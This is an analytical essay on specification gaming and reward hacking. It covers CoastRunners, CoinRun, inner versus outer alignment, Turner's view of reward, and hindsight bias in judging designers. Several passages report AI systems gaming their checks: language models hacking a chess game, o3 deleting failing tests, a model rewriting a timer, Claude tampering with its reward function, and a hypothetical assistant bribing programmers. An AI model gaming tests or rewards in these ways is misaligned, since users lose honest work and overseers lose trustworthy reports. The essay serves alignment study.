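The rule of checking whether bad behaviour scores high or low on the original reward works only if that reward has a value in the new situation. In CoinRun it does, because a program gives reward for touching the coin wherever it is. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical future programming assistant for which the value is unclear. Programmers reward the assistant by merging its useful code, and it learns to get people to click "merge", eventually by bribing them. The failure is outer if the reward is a click, because bribes earn clicks, but inner if the reward is the programmers' honest judgement, which bribes don't earn. Nobody was bribed in training, so training doesn't determine which of these the reward "really" was.

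*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay that sets out several versions of the distinction, offers a way around this. One version classifies misbehaviour by its cause, judged by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent it. For the boat, a different reward would probably have been enough. In CoinRun, any reward for reaching the coin in the training levels also rewards reaching the right-hand end, so no correction to the reward would have helped, and the designers had to change the levels. The food experiment belongs with CoinRun. This is the most useful of the essay's versions because it sorts failures by what would repair them. The essay describes this distinction as a matter of degree, however, since rewards and the learner's own tendencies both contribute to every action.

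Whether a failure counts as inner or outer can also change as techniques improve. The essay mentions speculative proposals to reward networks for their internal activity as well as their actions. If these worked, some failures that now count as inner would count as outer, because they would be failures to penalize the right activity.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* treats the boundary between the two as a choice about responsibility. People expect a narrow system to learn some things without being told, and they blame the training process when it doesn't. With a more general system, they may expect the reward function to cover the same things. The essay recommends deciding in advance which part is responsible for what. This is sensible for an engineering team, but the words "outer" and "inner" then can't settle a dispute over fault, because drawing the line already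 assigns the fault.

Turner goes further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), where he objects to the division as a plan for building safe systems. The plan is to find an objective that captures what people want, then train a system to pursue exactly that objective. He argues that each half is harder than the original problem and that neither is necessary.

The objective has to be safe for a very capable agent to maximize. Turner's example is an agent that should make diamonds and chooses plans by how many diamonds a judge expects from them. If training succeeds completely, the agent cares about the judge's estimate and gains by fooling the judge. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective will have inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to its purpose. The agent must also care about the objective and nothing else, and he knows of no mind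 like that. People's brains have reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing that circuitry's output.

Turner sees reward as a tool that shapes a network, in the way that a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel needn't look like the statue. Dog trainers already work this way when they reward an early step that they don't want for its own sake. On this view, a reward that misdescribes the goal can still produce the right behaviour. Target points might have trained a good racer on a course without a lagoon. The mistake with the boat would then be that these points, on this course, reinforced circling, and not that they failed to express the idea of a race. (Turner's related claim, that trained agents needn't have reward as their goal, bears on whether the boat "wanted" points.)

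In his essay, Turner responds to an imagined defender of the division, who says that developers control reward functions much better than they control what a network learns. Turner agrees, but doesn't think this makes reward functions the right thing to reason about. The defender also doubts that anyone will understand training well enough to shape values deliberately. Turner concedes that a precise theory is unlikely to arrive in time and says he would become more pessimistic if his approach had produced no tested insights within about a year. His largest concession is that rewarding a chess program for winning works well, because the rules define a win exactly and a computer can check it.

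A boat race is much closer to chess than to human values because a program can check whether a boat has crossed the finish line. So on Turner's account, the ordinary approach of rewarding the intended result is reasonable for CoastRunners. His objection is stronger where nobody can write such a check, and the boat race is a poor example for either side in those cases.

Some of the people who established the terms have also narrowed their claims. Turner quotes a later remark by Hubinger that the terminology's "biggest mistake" was to presume that one builds an aligned system by finding an aligned loss function (the supervised-learning counterpart of a reward) and then a model that optimizes it. He also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who doesn't think one can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner, and who uses the words mostly for a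 two-step plan. These remarks weaken the case for using the division to classify finished systems or for treating it as the only route to safe ones. They don't affect the narrower finding from CoinRun that a correct reward on an unvaried set of levels can produce an agent that ignores what the reward was for.

Work from 2025 and 2026 on the older exploits has kept the word "misalignment" more than the distinction between outer and inner alignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the word for a fault in a reward function, and the 2025 textbook case study classifies CoastRunners under misaligned objectives. The two 2026 papers that reuse the gridworlds use the term "reward hacking" and, like Leike and colleagues in 2017, classify environments by whether the visible reward matches the hidden score. This shows whether each environment has an outer alignment problem without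 requiring anyone to find out what the agent learned. The outer/inner distinction persists mainly in essays on AI safety, some of which still linked to *Outer vs inner misalignment* as recently as January 2026.

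## The objection that the agent did exactly what it was told

Programmers like to remark that a computer does what you tell it to do, not what you want. Applied to exploits, the remark becomes an argument against calling them misalignment at all:

1. The reward or fitness function tells the system what to do.
2. The system did what the function told it to do.
3. A system that does what it is told is not misaligned.

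The fault therefore lies with whoever wrote the function.

This argument goes further than the designer-error reading requires. Someone can hold that an exploit comes from a faulty specification, and should be fixed there, without claiming that the system is sound. But the stronger argument is a natural one, and parts of it appear in the literature. Amodei and colleagues made part of it in 2016, when they wrote that a programming error that gives a huge reward is, for the agent, just a feature of its environment. The programmers who asked the physicists why their carbon model had missed an edge case were making part of it too. All three premises have problems, though not all of those problems support the other side.

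### What a reward does to an agent

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, supports the idea that a reward tells an agent what to do. It describes the field as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner opened *Reward is not the optimization target* with that sentence and argued that it is misleading. It describes what engineers use the method for, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of the trained network's goal.

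The difference is visible in the arithmetic of the simplest policy-gradient method, which belongs to the family of algorithms Turner had in mind. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and afterwards collects a return $G$. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that action and $\alpha$ is a small constant, the learning rate. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return sets how far the parameters move.

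Suppose a boat can turn left or right at a headland, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets its probability of turning left to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ it turns left half the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, a left turn that earns a return of 10 raises $\theta$ by 0.5 and the probability of a left turn to 62%. A return of 20 would have raised the probability to 73%, and a return of 0 would have left it at 50%. The network never receives the return as an order, or even as information unless engineers feed it in or the game shows it on the screen.

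Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" as a reminder that reward is not an instruction. The update after a rewarded left turn strengthens whatever computation produced the turn, whether or not that computation had anything to do with points. A fitness function is even less like an instruction. Sims used one to choose which genes to copy, and it gave his towers no instructions.

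So "told" is a metaphor here, and the boat did not obey the score the way an employee obeys a manager. This somewhat weakens the objection, but also the misaligned-optimization reading, because a boat that never received the score as a goal may not have been pursuing it.

Some systems do fit the premise. A program that calculates how much reward each course of action would earn, then takes the best one, uses the reward function itself to decide what to do. Turner's argument doesn't cover such programs, and one of them may have controlled the boat, since OpenAI's post doesn't name the algorithm.

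A defender of the objection can also argue that the instruction went to the training algorithm, not the boat. The algorithm's task was to find a policy with a high return, and it found one. This is true, but it defends only the algorithm, not the policy it trained. In CoinRun the algorithm also found a policy with a high return, but that policy ran past the coin when the coin was moved.

When language models began to exploit the programs that graded their work, people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He answered by separating two behaviours that the phrase "reward hacking" had covered since 2016. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. An example of *specification gaming* is writing the expected test answers into a program instead of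 writing a program that works them out. Turner says that people have observed almost purely specification gaming, and that his essay was about reward optimization.

As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, by gradual steps, to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is a low rate for a function that was plainly broken, but it measures only tampering, and a system could choose its actions for the sake of reward without ever touching the mechanism. Turner concedes that nobody can reliably test for this yet, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how people write about AI, treating reward as a step towards something else, or valuing reward itself. Similarly, a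 person whom aliens trained with a points system might work hard for points only so that the aliens would end the training.

Turner has therefore proposed a test based on a system's choices. He would call a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, meaning more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a system spontaneously, but he thinks it more likely than he did in 2022. He argued then that an agent would learn about reward too late in training for it to become the agent's main goal. He no longer endorses that argument because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

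His critics mostly questioned how clean the separation was. One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 do want, in a weak sense, to solve the task, but that "the task" as they treat it is closer to what a grader accepts than to what the user intends. This critic thought such a model wouldn't short-circuit its own reward, but that a stronger drive of the same kind could make training dangerous for similar reasons. Another raised the case of a model that had to make a function run as fast as possible and rewrote the timer to report zero, which could count as either tampering with the measurement or gaming the instruction. A third commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera, which makes the case gaming, but granted that there are probably edge cases. GenProg's deletion of the answer files is similarly hard to classify.

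None of these replies makes the premise true as stated. A drive to satisfy graders would be a product of training, and the designers would not have told the model to have it. But if training regularly produces that drive, the objector's description is roughly right for the models that have it, since they would be aiming at what the grader rewards.

### Which instruction the system followed

Whether a system did what it was told depends on what counts as the instruction. Feldt's written criterion for his aircraft brakes was low force. The programs that overflowed the force calculation received excellent scores while violating that criterion about as badly as possible.

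| Case | Served the purpose? | Met the criterion as written? | Earned a high computed score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat circles the lagoon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sims's towers fall over | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feldt's programs overflow the force | No | No | Yes |
| A GenProg candidate deletes the answer files | No | No | Yes |
| The CoinRun agent passes the moved coin | No | No | No |

A defender of the objection can point to the last column and say that the running code is the real instruction. That covers every row except CoinRun, but every program does what its code makes it do, including payroll software that pays the wrong people. An evolved program would have done what it was told however it behaved, as long as it scored well. On this reading, the premise that the agent did what it was told can't help anyone separate an aligned system from a misaligned one.

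The middle column gives the premise a definite meaning, under which it is true of the boat and the towers but false of the brakes and the missing files. The objection is strongest for CoastRunners, where the points worked just as the game's makers intended, but it is a mistake to extend it to all the exploits.

When a system takes requests in words, the request is another candidate for what the agent was told. In an argument about terminology, one participant considered a case where a user asked o3 to debug some code and it deleted a failing test. The participant questioned whether the model was doing well on any objective. The user didn't want cheating, so they wouldn't have rated the result well afterwards. Deleting a test isn't debugging, so the model didn't satisfy the literal request either. If the user had written "don't cheat", the model would have done the opposite of what was specified.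 This participant wanted to stop calling such cases reward hacking or specification gaming, and suggested alternatives such as "loophole-finding".

Another participant thought the older term could still apply to a model that regularly produces results users accept while secretly doing something else, because the users' impression is then the proxy. The term would not apply to a model that edits the tests and fools nobody.

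The disagreement arises because "what it was told" could mean either the reward the model was trained on or the request it was given. These can conflict. For example, training may have rewarded any output that passed the tests, while the user may have asked for honest work. A model that games the tests has then done what training rewarded but not what the user asked, so anyone raising the objection has to say which one counts.

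### Aligned with the score or with the people

The premise that an obedient system can't be misaligned depends partly on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the specification rewards, the premise is true by definition, and the circling boat was aligned. Most people who write about exploits judge by the designer's intention instead. Rudner and Toner's brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and DeepMind's 2020 post both count an exploit as a failure even though it satisfies the specification.

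Paul Christiano proposed a third standard in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". His example is an AI that goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. Christiano still calls this AI aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted, and his definition does not cover competence or knowledge.

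By Christiano's definition, the boat was not aligned with the researchers, because nothing in it was trying to do what they wanted. The same is true of a bottle cap. The definition is useful for systems that can form some idea of what a person wants and then act on it or not, so the boat's failure to meet it is not alarming.

Ordinary life also supplies a counterexample to the premise. Workers in a dispute sometimes "work to rule", following every regulation to the letter so that output falls. Their employer can't accuse them of disobedience, but no one would say that they are on the employer's side. The tactic is hostile because the workers know what the employer wants, just as the student who copies homework knows what the teacher wants. Literal obedience is no defence for someone who knows what was intended, but it is a much better defence for a system that has access only to the literal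 instructions.

The dispute about how to classify the old cases is nearly all verbal. If we drop the word "aligned", no disagreement about CoastRunners remains. Everyone accepts that the game gave points for targets, that the agent scored more points than human players, that the researchers had wanted a race, and that there is no sign the agent had any idea of one.

Two disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on terms. People differ on whether engineers should build systems that make up for gaps in a specification or focus on writing better specifications. They also differ on whether stronger optimizers will do more damage with the same faulty score, which no definition can settle.

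The wording still matters in practice. Someone who accepts the objection has a reason to stop investigating once they find a fault in the reward. This does little harm in the boat case, but in CoinRun the objection would lead an engineer to look for a mistake in the reward function, which had none.

### Genies that take wishes literally

Writers on AI were using stories about wishes to argue about literal obedience years before the boat race. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so the user experiences only a future in which it does. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the Pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she ends up from the building's centre. The gas main explodes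 and throws her body away from the building.

The Pump has no mind, so it can't have misunderstood or twisted the wish. It selects futures by a measure, much as Sims's procedure selected creatures. Adding conditions helps only a little. If you require that she be alive, she may survive with terrible injuries, and there is always something else you care about but forgot to mention. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only with a genie that already judges outcomes by the same standards as the person wishing. Any shorter instruction leaves out most of what the person cares about.

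Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected to people extending such stories to superintelligent machines. In a typical version, designers tell a superintelligent machine to make people happy, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. In *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence* (2012), he argued that this machine is impossible as described. It would have to understand people well enough to defeat all their attempts to stop it, yet fail to understand that nobody who asked for happiness meant a drip.

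In *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), Rob Bensinger agreed that a superintelligent system would understand what its makers meant, but replied that it wouldn't necessarily act on that understanding. The system acts on whatever criterion its makers built into it, even if it knows they meant something else. The makers can't just tell it to do what they mean, because they have to build in that goal while the system is still too limited to understand it.

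Loosemore made his case again in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), arguing that such stories assume a machine that treats its own conclusions as beyond question, even when everything else it knows indicates that its reasoning has gone wrong. He called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thought a machine with that defect would be too unreliable to become dangerous.

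Loosemore and Bensinger were describing different machines. Loosemore is right about a system that receives its goal in ordinary language and has to interpret it before acting. A grotesque reading is then a failure of competence, which a highly capable system should avoid. Bensinger is right about a system that ranks plans by a fixed numerical rule and uses its knowledge of people only to predict what each plan will lead to. Better understanding makes those predictions more accurate but doesn't change the rule. Intelligence alone doesn't determine which kind of system an engineer has built.

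Language models weaken the part of Bensinger's argument about timing. They learn from text what people usually mean by a request before any reinforcement learning begins, so developers can aim that training at a concept the model already has. Turner now thinks that getting a language model to adopt a given priority is much easier than he expected in 2022, partly because one can often just tell it to. But the model also learns the concept of reward from the same text, and training could strengthen that concept instead. Understanding what people want is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient.

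The old exploits are not evidence for Loosemore or Bensinger, because the boat and the falling towers understood nothing about their makers. Both men were talking about systems that can understand their makers, and Bensinger was concerned with those that do and still act against their makers' wishes.

### The landscapers

A later argument, in the comments on Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* (2025), was about when a failure to follow instructions reflects on whoever was given them. The post was a fundraising appeal by Palisade, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, and the argument concerned its chess study. In that study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues instructed language models to win against a chess engine and found that some would hack the game. A commenter who posts as 1a3orn thought the instruction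 was too loose for the result to reveal much about the models, and used two stories to explain why.

In one story, you hire landscapers, wave an arm at an area full of scattered branches, and ask them to clean up the mess. They clear the branches, but they also demolish a small, immaculate white gazebo that stands there. In a second story, the request and the gesture are the same, but the area contains your modern art project instead of a gazebo. The project is a set of unlabeled branches stuck roughly into the dirt, and the landscapers clear it away too. 1a3orn argued that the demolished gazebo gives you reason to ask what sort of people these landscapers are, while the lost artwork is only evidence that you are bad at giving instructions.

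Some invented numbers make the reasoning explicit. Suppose one crew in ten has a serious problem with taking instructions. Such a crew would demolish the gazebo 30% of the time, and a good crew would do so 1% of the time. After seeing the gazebo in pieces, you should put the probability that you hired a bad crew at

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.3}{0.1\times 0.3+0.9\times 0.01}\approx 77\%.$$

Suppose instead that a bad crew would clear away the artwork 90% of the time and a good one 80% of the time, because it looks just like the mess. The same calculation gives about an 11% chance that the crew is bad, barely above the initial 10%. The damage is equally real in both cases, but it is evidence of a bad crew only to the extent that a good crew would have been less likely to cause it.

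1a3orn used this to pose a dilemma about the term "specification gaming". If every ambiguous instruction counts, anyone can produce endless examples by giving bad instructions, and those examples will reveal very little about the system. Otherwise, the instructions have to be good enough that a failure reveals some defect in the system.

By this standard, the boat's behavior reveals little about the agent controlling it. Any learner rewarded only with the game's points and good enough to discover the lagoon would have had the same reason to stay there. Human players behaved differently, but they already knew what a boat race is.

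Another commenter objected that nobody had ever applied such a standard to specification gaming. 1a3orn had first said the wrecked gazebo suggested that the landscapers were either malicious or lacked background knowledge. The commenter replied that the boat bore no ill will, and that knowing more about what people want wouldn't have changed what it did. In the commenter's view, the boat's behaviour still matters because people are nowhere near able to specify fully what they want from AI systems, and a more powerful system with a faulty objective could do serious harm without malice.

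The reply is right about malice, but it doesn't refute the argument. 1a3orn rewrote the stories without either explanation, so that the gazebo gives a reason to look into how the landscapers take instructions and the artwork doesn't. The other commenter found the new version much clearer, and said the chess study was interesting because it raised the question of how bad instructions have to be before current systems go wrong. The commenter thought they have to be reasonably bad. A careless user can easily set off an exploit, but preventing one doesn't take enormous effort for most low-stakes tasks.

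That question can be answered by degree, which makes it more useful than asking whether the instructor or the crew was to blame. In the highway experiment by Pan and colleagues, the same faulty reward did far more harm with larger networks. It is as if you waved at the same mess in front of one crew with rakes and another with a bulldozer. The instruction is equally bad, so the difference in damage comes from the crew. The two stories can't show this because they change what stands near the branches and keep the landscapers the same.

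The analogy also fails because the landscapers have to choose among the possible meanings of a wave of the arm, while the game's points were exact. A participant in the discussion described the boat's task as ambiguous too, but the agent had nothing to interpret. It also couldn't have asked a question if it had been in doubt, whereas a landscaper who isn't sure about a pile of branches can ask the homeowner. The boat is more like a robot mower that someone has set to cover the whole lawn, including the flower bed.

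1a3orn is right that a collection of bad instructions is not a finding about the systems that receive them, and this applies to Krakovna's list as much as to the chess study. But we can learn more from these examples than 1a3orn's conclusion suggests when the instructor was trying to get the instructions right. Krčah and the experts whom Booth and colleagues tested were capable people doing their best. Their failures are evidence that the next person who writes a reward may fail too, whoever is at fault.

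Palisade Research concedes part of 1a3orn's case in the post itself. It describes most current research on model behaviour as existence proofs, which establish that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions but reveal less than researchers would like about when and why it does. It says it is building tools to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically. Such experiments would test the same instruction on many models and many instructions on the same model, which could show how much of an exploit is due to the person giving the instruction and how much to the model.

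## Could the designers have foreseen the exploits?

A designer who tries hard to write a good reward and fails may still be at fault if they should have expected the failure. Courts face this question in negligence cases, where they call harm *foreseeable* if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it.

### Foreseeing a kind and foreseeing an instance

The American Law Institute's summary of negligence, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints, tells courts to weigh the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of preventing it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put these factors into a formula, which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe as the most cited standard of reasonable care. If $P$ is the probability of an injury, $L$ its cost and $B$ the cost of a precaution, a person who skips the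 precaution is negligent when

$$B < P \times L.$$

$P$ has to be the probability as it looked before the accident.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, shows how precisely harm must be foreseeable for someone to be liable for it. Workmen took a break and left a manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged 8 and 10, took a lamp down the hole and dropped it, causing an explosion that nobody could have foreseen and that badly burned one of them. The judges still held the defenders liable because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. According to one passage of the judgments, the defenders did not need to have envisaged "the precise concatenation of circumstances" that led to the accident. Lord Pearce added that they would not have been liable for an accident of a different type and kind from anything foreseeable.

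Owen (2009), a legal scholar, likewise treats foreseeability as a matter of the kind of harm and the kind of hazard. He also reports the standard complaint about the concept, which is that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing". The answer depends on how broadly one describes the event, and the boat race shows this well:

- *The agent will do something its designers don't want.* Anyone could foresee this, but it doesn't suggest any precaution.
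- *The boat will circle in an isolated lagoon, hitting three targets just as they reappear.* Hardly anyone could have predicted this without training an agent on the game.
- *The agent will keep collecting a repeatable reward for an intermediate step and never reach the goal.* Randløv and Alstrøm had described a case of this in 1998, with their circling bicycle, and Ng and colleagues had explained it by 1999.

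The last description is specific enough to act on. Before training, a designer could check whether the agent can collect the same points again without getting any closer to the goal. A well-read reward designer in 2016 could therefore have foreseen this kind of exploit, though not necessarily the particular exploit in the lagoon. But OpenAI's researchers didn't write the reward, so they would have had to examine a game that somebody else had made and discover that its targets reappeared.

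Simulator exploits divide in the same way. In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players train a squad of robots that evolve while the game is running. Lehman and colleagues report that players were encouraged to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. During development the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. The developers could hardly have been expected to know about that bug, but Sims had described creatures that exploited errors in his simulator in a 1994 publication, so they could have expected evolution to find some error in the engine.

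### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Anyone judging now whether the designers could have foreseen an exploit already knows that it happened. Before presenting their anecdotes, Lehman and colleagues warn that *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, may make the exploits look less surprising than they were. They ask readers to grant the experimenters "leeway" for failing to anticipate what is easy to recognise afterwards.

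Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) is a medical journal's reprint of the classic 1975 experiments on this bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible outcomes. One group received only this. Four other groups were each also told that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

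Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four reported outcomes in each, and the report raised the estimate in all 24 cases, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. A report roughly doubled the odds students gave an outcome, and it had more effect when the outcome had seemed unlikely.

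The reports also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who were told no outcome rated the relevance of this fact 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.11. Something similar probably happens to readers of the boat story. CoastRunners has a course, rival boats, collisions and a scoreboard, and the reappearing targets stand out mainly because we know what the agent did with them.

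Fischhoff then tested whether people can set the outcome aside. He asked another 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing it, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who hadn't been told the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. So a reader who tries to imagine being in Sims's or Krčah's position will probably overestimate how likely the exploit seemed beforehand.

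Kamin and Rachlinski looked for the same effect in judgments of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator through the winter to raise a new drawbridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost \$100,000 a year and a flood would cost \$1,000,000, so by Hand's formula the city should hire one if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence presented at a planning meeting. Others heard nearly the same evidence presented at a trial after a flood, and were told to judge the city by what it could have known when it decided.

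Of the 25 students at the planning meeting, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 at the trial, 29 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. For about half of the trial group, the judge also warned of hindsight and asked jurors to think of ways events might have turned out differently, but this made practically no difference.

The two groups also had different tasks, since a trial, unlike a meeting, invites people to assign blame. The 10% threshold may also have enlarged the gap. Many students gave the flood a probability of 5% or 15%, so a slightly higher estimate could turn an acquittal into a finding of negligence. But real judgments of fault have thresholds as well, including judgments about whether a designer "should have known".

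### How large the bias is

Later studies have found hindsight bias of varying size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. They estimated that the bias would change nobody's decisions in some circumstances and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others, depending on how familiar the task is and the kind of outcome people learn about.

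Direct replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and a pooled effect of 0.12 across all their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto in 2024, but its result is worded so similarly to the Brazilian one that they may be the same study.

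The evidence supports giving the experimenters some leeway, but not excusing them entirely. Even in Fischhoff's original data, hindsight typically distorted probability estimates by about 11 percentage points. That could make a borderline case look like a blunder, but it wouldn't make a remote possibility look like a certainty.

Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are generally in a good position to report their own surprise, and there is little reason to doubt that Feldt or Ofria was surprised. But their surprise does not settle whether they were negligent, which depends on what a reasonable person would have expected. A driver who never checks the brakes can be sincerely surprised when they fail and still be negligent.

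A study of professional judges suggests that hindsight may distort judgments about whether a specific harm was foreseeable more than judgments about whether some harm was. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal case with or without its outcome. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew the outcome rated that specific harm as more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence as a result. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether some harm in general had been foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan caution that judges who knew the outcome may have had it in mind when they answered the general question, while the others had to guess what the question referred to. Still, the study is a reason to trust the claim that designers should have expected some exploit a little more than the claim that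 they should have expected the one that occurred.

Making people explain how the same facts could have led to a different outcome does seem to reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the successful experiments required participants to state such reasons, whereas their own jurors only had to think about them. For the boat, one could write down that the agent might have raced normally, since the course has targets too, or got stuck against the shore, or never learned to steer. All of these outcomes fit what the researchers knew before training, so listing them makes the lagoon exploit look like one possibility among several.

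### The argument from fifty loopholes

In December 2019, Krakovna responded to the criticism that exploits are obvious by writing that any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but 50 are much less so.

The number of loopholes on her list doesn't quite excuse the designers. No designer had to foresee all 50, because the examples come from dozens of separate projects, and most designers faced one or two. The list would be just as long if each designer had missed something obvious.

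The argument works much better for a single complicated project. Suppose a reward function and its simulator have 20 possible flaws, and a careful designer catches each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

A designer can be 95% sure of having dealt with each particular flaw and should still expect to have missed something, without being able to say what. The designer can therefore foresee that there will probably be some exploit, even if each specific exploit is unlikely.

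The list excuses a designer who misses a particular loophole, since so many capable people have missed one, but designers can't claim that nobody could have expected an exploit at all. Using old exploits to predict new ones is ordinary learning from experience, not hindsight bias, which occurs when we use an outcome to decide how predictable that same outcome was. Fischhoff himself describes an imaginary judge who has seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, and who then hears of another Gurka victory. The judge may properly raise the estimated chance that the Gurkas will win the next war, in the simplest case from two in four to three in five.

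Krakovna's list is still poor evidence of how likely an exploit is, because it doesn't include the projects in which nothing went wrong. The students in Kamin and Rachlinski's study had better evidence about the risk of a flood, because a meteorologist told them that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. Booth and colleagues' later tests of how experts write rewards come closer to measuring how often exploits occur.

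What a reasonable designer should have expected also depends on the date. Until 2018, researchers shared most of the evolutionary stories only in person, so a newcomer to the field in 1997 might never have heard one. By 2020, a designer could find about 60 examples with a web search, so the same oversight was harder to excuse.

### What reasonable care required

Hand's formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss it would prevent, gives a rough idea of what designers owed. Suppose a research team thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent's score is misleading, and that relying on a misleading score would waste 40 hours of work. The expected loss is 2 hours, so the team should spend ten minutes watching the trained agent. It could reasonably skip searching the whole game beforehand for every place where an agent might loop, since that could take a week. If the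 same mistake would waste 10,000 hours, the expected loss is 500 hours, and reasonable care includes the search too.

Lehman and colleagues note a result from computer science that also supports watching optimizers over trying to predict them: for many programs, nobody can determine the outcome without running the program. When a designer can't deduce what an optimizer will find, they can still run it and look at what it does instead of judging by the score alone.

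Most of the designers on record did fairly well by this standard. The table lists the clue that exposed each exploit and the fix that followed.

| Exploit | What gave it away | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The boat circles the lagoon | The researchers watched it | None reported |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Nearly perfect scores came too soon for a hard problem | Feldt traced the fault to the simulator |
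| GenProg's deleted answer files | Many perfect scores appeared at once, from programs that were plainly broken on inspection | The researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour |
| Networks that ignored the food | They had almost no connections | The researchers randomized the order of food and poison |
| Ofria's organisms | Replication rates rose when he expected them to stay flat | He changed the test's inputs, then tracked lines of descent |
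| NERO's wall-climbing robots | They walked up walls | The developers fixed the loophole |

In several of these cases, the numbers looked wrong to someone who knew what to expect. Feldt first looked for bugs in his evolutionary algorithm and suspected the simulator only after finding none. The boat's high score was less suspicious because a researcher would hope to see one from a good racing agent.

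Watching helps only if the observer can recognise a bad result. Schoenauer's team needed an expert to see that its high-scoring maps of underground rock were absurd, whereas almost anyone could recognise a bad result from the boat or Krčah's jumping creatures.

These records can't show that designers usually take such care, because the collection can't include exploits that nobody noticed. They do show that careful people caught exploits with methods that took little effort, which counts against anyone who skips those methods.

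It is harder to say whether the OpenAI team should also have checked for repeatable points before training. The literature gave them reason to, and the check might have taken an hour. But the team was going to watch the agent anyway, the boat was in a video game, and a misleading result would have wasted only a little research time. Under Hand's formula, the omission is minor at most. There would be no legal claim either, since a plaintiff has to show damage, and nobody outside the project suffered any.

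Fischhoff thought that blaming people for surprises they met with limited information was unfair and self-defeating, unless someone admitted that the system was fallible and improved it. A research group that reprimands the person who wrote a bad reward, but still judges its agents only by their scores, will probably miss the next exploit too.

### Why the creature and the agent are not at fault

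To call someone negligent is to compare what they did with what they would have done if they had given reasonable thought to the harm they might cause. Only something that could have thought about that harm, and acted differently because of it, can be negligent. Sims could have considered whether a tall creature would score well by falling, but the creature had no expectations, and selection had fixed its shape before the test began.

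An agent in a game is a slightly harder case, because many learning algorithms do predict something. The critic that Langosco and colleagues examined in CoinRun estimated future reward, and the CoastRunners agent may have had one too. But that critic would have predicted points, and nothing the agent received during training indicated that the researchers wanted a race, so more careful prediction could not have revealed the problem.

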